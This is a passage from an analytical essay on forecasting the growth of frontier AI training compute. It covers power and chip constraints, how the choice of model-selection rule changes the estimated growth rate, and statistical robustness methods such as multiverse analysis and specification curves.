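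Pilz and colleagues' forecast for 2030, however, uses the slower rates for all leading systems. It starts from xAI's Colossus in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, and projects a June 2030 system with 2 million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power requirement of 9 gigawatts. They judged the chips and the money attainable but expected power to become the main constraint, since 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Using their growth rate for the power needs of company-owned systems (2.16x a year instead of 1.95x) would raise the requirement to about 17 gigawatts. If 9 gigawatts at one site is already doubtful, the faster rate affects the projected power shortfall more than the size of the system that gets built. They expected companies to respond by spreading training runs across several sites, which would make the size of the largest site a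 weaker guide to the size of the largest run.

In Epoch AI's model-count projection, a physical limit overrode a trend. Epoch first put the cost of hardware for the largest training run in 2030 at about $300 billion. It then added up the power needed for all the models in the scenario, found the total too high, and cut the figure to $200 billion. The revised scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training, roughly half the power Epoch expected all AI data centers to have by then. In the aggressive scenario, Epoch cut the cost of the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, and training still needed about 700 gigawatts.

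The stated growth rate is hard to reconcile with the revised cost. Epoch started from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and described investment as growing about 3x a year, which would bring it to about $730 billion by the beginning of 2030. Reaching the revised $200 billion takes only 2.3x a year. Combined with the scenario's other assumptions, 1.3x a year from better hardware and 1.13x from longer training, this gives compute growth of about 3.4x a year, compared with the stated 4.6x. Lowering the cost after the power check accounts for only a small part of that difference, since the original $300 billion would have implied about 3.7x. Unless the dates refer to something else, the scenario's stated and implied rates differ by nearly as much as the rates from Epoch's new and old frontier definitions.

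Chip supply is less restrictive. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4's training run would take about 40,000 H100s a full year. Companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the run used about 0.2 percent of the computing that stock could do in a year. If the stock grows 2.5x a year, in line with Epoch's current estimate for new chip capacity, the largest run's share would reach about 1.4 percent after five years of training-compute growth at 3.7x a year, or about 8.5 percent at 5.3x. The world could supply enough chips for either, although one company might struggle to obtain and power so many.

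Some forecasts avoid choosing a set of frontier models by starting from hardware. According to Kumar and Manning, the 3.4x annual growth in *AI 2027* is the product of 2.25x growth in the supply of AI computing power and 1.5x growth in the share of it that AI workloads use. That figure covers all AI workloads, including serving customers, so the forecaster still has to decide how much goes to the largest training run. Epoch's *AI in 2030* projects a 1,000-fold increase in the largest model's compute between 2025 and 2030, or about 4x a year. Epoch's headline rate of 5x a year would give about 3,100-fold.

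Construction delays could matter more than any of these differences. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting a few hundred chips takes almost no time, building a large data center takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Companies also want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the delays, Epoch's best guess was 2035.

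For that roughly 67-fold increase in training compute, the choice between growth rates of 3.7x and 5.3x a year moves the date by only eight months, while the construction delays move it by five years. Epoch was unsure of the size of the construction delays' effect and thought the added delay might be about half as long. It also noted that a company could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of its chips.

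Spending figures from late 2026 don't yet show the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, both faster than the 2.2x in the earlier projection. If the companies bought chips at average prices, with compute per dollar improving 1.49x a year, their total compute would be growing about 6x and 4.5x a year. Training compute could then grow 5x a year with little or no change in its share of the total.

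## How to report a trend and its sensitivity

An analyst should write down the question before choosing a rule, because a growth factor that answers one question correctly can be misleading for another. "How fast is frontier compute growing?" doesn't specify an estimand (the quantity to be estimated), because "frontier compute" could refer to the largest training run to date, to leading developers' models in general or to every model that a law covers.

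### Matching the rule to the question

| Question | Suitable rule | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the largest training run be? | Record-setting models, with a top-N fit as a check | Compute on a stated date |
| How much compute will a typical leading developer use for a top model? | Running top N | Growth factor and current level |
| How fast are projects that are large for their time growing? | Z-score rule | Growth factor |
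| How many models will a law with a constant threshold cover? | Fixed floor at the legal threshold | Number of models |
| How many models will a threshold that moves with the frontier cover? | Band below the record | Number of models |

Few models set records, so an analyst forecasting the largest run usually uses the slope of a top-N fit and assumes that the ratio of the record to the rest of the list stays constant. That ratio can change quickly. At the end of 2024, the record holder, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had used 2.4 times as much compute as the tenth-largest model. Four months later, after xAI released Grok 3, the record was 13 or 17 times the tenth-largest known value, depending on which of Epoch's two estimates for Grok 3 is right. Anyone who applies a top-ten slope to the record should also report this ratio.

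The running top N suits questions about leading developers. However, it counts models rather than companies, so one company can hold most of the places, as Google did at the end of 2022. An analyst who wants to describe the typical developer could keep only each company's largest model.

For a legal threshold, the useful result is the number of models above it. The analyst should report this number with the assumed growth rate and the assumed split of compute between large and small models.

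### What to publish

A reader should be able to repeat the estimate and see which choices it depends on. That requires:

- **The rule in words and in code.** Words alone can fail, as when Epoch described Lohn's "at least 10 percent" of the record as "within 10 percent". Code also settles details such as ties, the order of filtering and ranking, and whether fine-tuned versions count.
- **A dated copy of the database.** Code that downloads the live version will give a different answer next year. Epoch has cut its estimate for AlphaGo Zero to about 1/500 of the earlier value.
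- **The selected models, with their compute values and the basis for each estimate.** A reader can then spot a doubtful entry like FLAN 137B, which a slope would hide.
- **Results under at least one rule from each family.** The families are records and bands below them, rankings, comparisons with the rest of the field, and fixed floors. The top 5, top 10 and top 20 all belong to one family.
- **Other periods and other shapes of trend.** The analyst should move the start date by a year or two and try a straight line, a bend and a jump.
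- **Fits without the most influential models.** After deleting a model, the analyst should apply the rule again, because the deletion may let other models in.
- **The forecast under each variant.** A difference that looks small in the growth factor may be large in the forecast, or the reverse.

Most of this can go in an appendix. The main text needs the question, the rule, the result and whichever alternative changes the result most.

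### Methods from statistics

The checklist produces 108 fits when six rules are combined with three start years, three trend shapes and two ways of counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Researchers in psychology and other social sciences have developed methods for handling sets of results like this.

Multiverse analysis repeats an analysis on every reasonable version of the data. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, looks back at the 2016 paper that introduced the name, which Gelman co-wrote. That paper re-examined a claim that women's religious and political views change with fertility during the menstrual cycle, in different ways for single women and women in relationships. Testing the claim meant deciding which days counted as fertile, whether women who were dating counted as single, and whom to exclude. Reasonable answers to such questions produced 120 versions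 of the first study's data. The original researchers had found a statistically significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 versions gave one.

The same exercise showed which choices mattered. For some outcomes in a second study, the conclusion depended mainly on how the analyst classified women who were dating, which a clearer survey question could have settled. A multiverse for training compute could also show which choices matter. If most of the variation came from whether self-play was counted, for example, a clearer definition of training compute would help more than additional regressions. The analyst would have to exclude some combinations of choices from the start. For instance, an analyst can't test for a bend in 2018 among models above 10^23 FLOP, because almost no model had reached that level by then.

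Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a related method with three steps. First, the analyst lists the reasonable specifications, meaning complete sets of analytic choices. Each must fit the theory, be statistically valid as far as the analyst can tell, and not duplicate another. Second, the analyst runs them all and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each marked underneath, so readers can see whether all the low estimates come from one choice. Third, the analyst tests whether a similar curve could easily have arisen if there were no effect.

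Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, which had already drawn four published critiques. Of 1,728 reasonable specifications, 1,704 gave an effect in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran the analysis each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled data sets, so the real result was not unusual. The evidence was stronger for a second claim, from an experiment with fictitious résumés, that employers call back applicants with distinctively Black names less often. All 90 specifications gave an effect in that direction, and 85 were significant.

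For compute trends, the last step would need changing, because training compute is known to have grown. An analyst could shuffle release dates among the models, which would remove the growth and show how much slope a rule creates when compute has no trend. But subtracting that amount from the real slope would be a mistake, because the rule has a different effect when compute is growing. Applying every rule to the same resamples is a better way to compare them.

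Both methods depend on one team thinking of all the sensible choices. In a many-analyst study, several teams analyze the same data and each makes its own choices. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. All the teams had the same records of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Their estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained the spread in estimates.

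That project covered one question, which might have been unusually difficult. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a much broader test, in which at least five analysts re-examined each of 100 published claims. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, but the analysts unanimously supported only 34 of the claims. Conclusions from experiments held up more often than those from observational data, which is the only kind available for compute trends.

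The estimates by OpenAI, Lyzhov, Sevilla and colleagues, and Lohn resemble an unplanned many-analyst study, except that the analysts also used different data. A planned version would give several teams the same copy of Epoch's database and ask how fast the compute of the largest training runs has grown since 2018, without defining "largest". The results would show which definitions informed people choose on their own. Five teams, for example, could still miss a sensible definition, a limit that Aczel and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

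### What the spread of results means

The main objection to large grids is that they can mix sensible analyses with poor ones and combine analyses of different questions. Rohrer and colleagues make the same objection to many-analyst projects. They cite a reanalysis of the soccer data that narrowed the question to racial bias and ran 486 reasonable models. The median odds ratio barely changed, at 1.28, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06, because much of the original spread had come from teams answering different questions.

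The gap between the growth estimates under Epoch's old and new definitions is partly of this kind, so "3.7x to 5.3x a year" is not an uncertainty range for a single growth rate.

A related danger is that readers tend to assume the result that appears most often is the most likely to be right. Rohrer and colleagues, following earlier work on how to chart such results, call this the "illusion of probability". It could easily happen with Epoch's 2024 analysis, which contains 18 straight-line growth rates for 2010 to May 2024: one for all notable models, one for the old Z-score rule and one for each N from 5 to 20. The 16 rates for the different values of N all lie between 5.15x and 5.44x, so the median of the 18 is 5.3x. With only one result per rule, the rates are 3.7x, 4.1x and 5.3x, and the median is 4.1x. The median falls because this removes fifteen near-identical rates, although the evidence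 is the same.

Alternatively, the analyst can treat every result in the grid as possible and assign no probabilities. This suits a short table of selection rules if each rule helps answer the question, and the analyst should explain how it does. For example, this requirement would exclude the slope of models above a fixed floor from any estimate of frontier growth.

Researchers who justify their choices may still disagree. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that applied specification curves to the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team found only a small association. The other disputed some of the choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial association. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists, but they think the method can still separate real disagreements about which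 analyses are valid from differences that arise only because each side happened to report a different result.

Another reply is to weight the results by their relevance. This makes sense for results that answer the same question. For top-ten growth since about 2018, a trend with a bend gives 4.2x a year and a trend with a jump gives 4.8x. A common formula gives each fit a weight proportional to

exp(−BIC / 2)

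Here the weights are about 70 percent for the bend and 30 percent for the jump, which gives a weighted geometric mean of 4.4x. Equal weights give 4.5x, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The geometric mean of the 3.7x and 5.3x rates is also 4.4x, but that figure describes neither group of models. Aczel and colleagues likewise warn against "blanket rules" for combining results from different analyses.

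Analysts can also fix the rule in advance, so that they can't choose N after seeing the slopes. But the rule may still be wrong, and the results under other rules remain unknown. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest committing to the whole set of specifications instead. For compute trends, the analyst would name a main rule and a few alternatives, then apply all of them at each update. If the definition changed, as when Epoch moved from the top ten to the top five, the analyst would report results under both definitions for at least one update.

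### How current reporting compares

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis meets much of the checklist. It links to its code, gives bootstrap intervals and shows results with and without the two AlphaGo programs. Besides the straight, bent and jumping trends, it tests hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. For the top ten without the AlphaGo programs, the hyperbolic curve scored 39 BIC points worse than the straight line. Epoch also repeated its test for a jump at every N from 5 to 20, and the trend with a jump beat the straight line in every bootstrap sample. Those repeated tests appear to include the AlphaGo programs, since their top-ten slope matches the fit that includes them. They therefore can't show whether the jump would be as clear without those programs at other values of N.

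The main weakness is how little prominence Epoch gave the result under its old definition. Epoch says in the main text that the new definition gives a noticeably faster trend, but the old definition's 3.7x appears only in a footnote and is missing from the closing table of main results. Yet the check on N, which changed almost nothing, has its own appendix. Epoch disclosed both results, so the problem is one of emphasis, and one more row in the closing table would have fixed it.

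Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 is also fairly thorough. It varies N, tests the difference between two slopes across bootstrap samples, and links to its code. It also tries other start years and reports the largest change, which was in the growth of chip speed (1.6x a year from 2017, compared with 1.4x from 2018). However, all the variants use a running top N. The ranges in the table of growth rates run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they are 80 percent intervals and will look too precise next to the 90 percent intervals in the 2024 analysis.

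Epoch AI's trends dashboard gives training-compute growth as a single figure, 5x a year. Visitors can view it as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude, but they can't change the rule for selecting models. The accompanying text mentions the top five models but gives no interval. Even a brief dashboard has room for a line such as "top five language models since 2020, 90 percent interval 4x to 6x", with a link to results under other rules. Aczel and colleagues recommend separate robustness reports, written by independent analysts, for findings of particular scientific or social importance. A growth rate used in forecasts of regulation and power demand is a reasonable candidate for such a report.

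### A sample table and statement

The last column of the table shows how much compute the largest training run would use in December 2028 if each growth rate continued for five years from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The data end in May 2024.

| Rule and fit | Growth factor | 90% interval | Largest run in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running top 10, straight line | 5.3x a year | 4.9x to 5.7x | 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP |
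| All notable models, straight line | 4.1x a year | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Z-score above 0.76, straight line | 3.7x a year | 3.4x to 4.0x | 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Top 10 after a bend in 2018, without AlphaGo programs | 4.2x a year | 3.6x to 4.9x | 6.5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Top 10 after a jump in 2018, without AlphaGo programs | 4.8x a year | 3.8x to 6.0x | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Top 10 after a bend in 2018, with AlphaGo programs | 3.3x a year | 2.8x to 4.1x | 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP |
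| Top 10 after a jump in 2018, with AlphaGo programs | 4.4x a year | 3.7x to 5.3x | 8.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Record-setting models | Not in Epoch's analysis | | |
| Models within a factor of ten of the record | Not in Epoch's analysis | | |
| Fixed floor of 10^23 FLOP | 81 models by April 2024, and up to 86 more | | Not applicable |

The empty rows belong in the table because they show which families still need testing. For a forecast of the largest run, the most important gap is the missing record-setting fit. The two rows that include the AlphaGo programs use Epoch's old compute estimates, so an updated table would need to recalculate them. The projections differ about tenfold from lowest to highest, but the most relevant ones, from the top-ten fits since 2018, differ only twofold without the AlphaGo programs.

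A short statement for the main text could read:

> In Epoch AI's data for 2010 to May 2024, training compute grew 5.3x a year for models among the ten largest at release (90 percent interval 4.9x to 5.7x). It grew 4.1x a year for all notable models and 3.7x for models more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time. Since about 2018, the top-ten rate has probably been closer to 4.2x or 4.8x, depending on the shape of the fitted trend. At those rates, the largest training run of December 2028 would use roughly 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP if its lead over the other large models stays the same.
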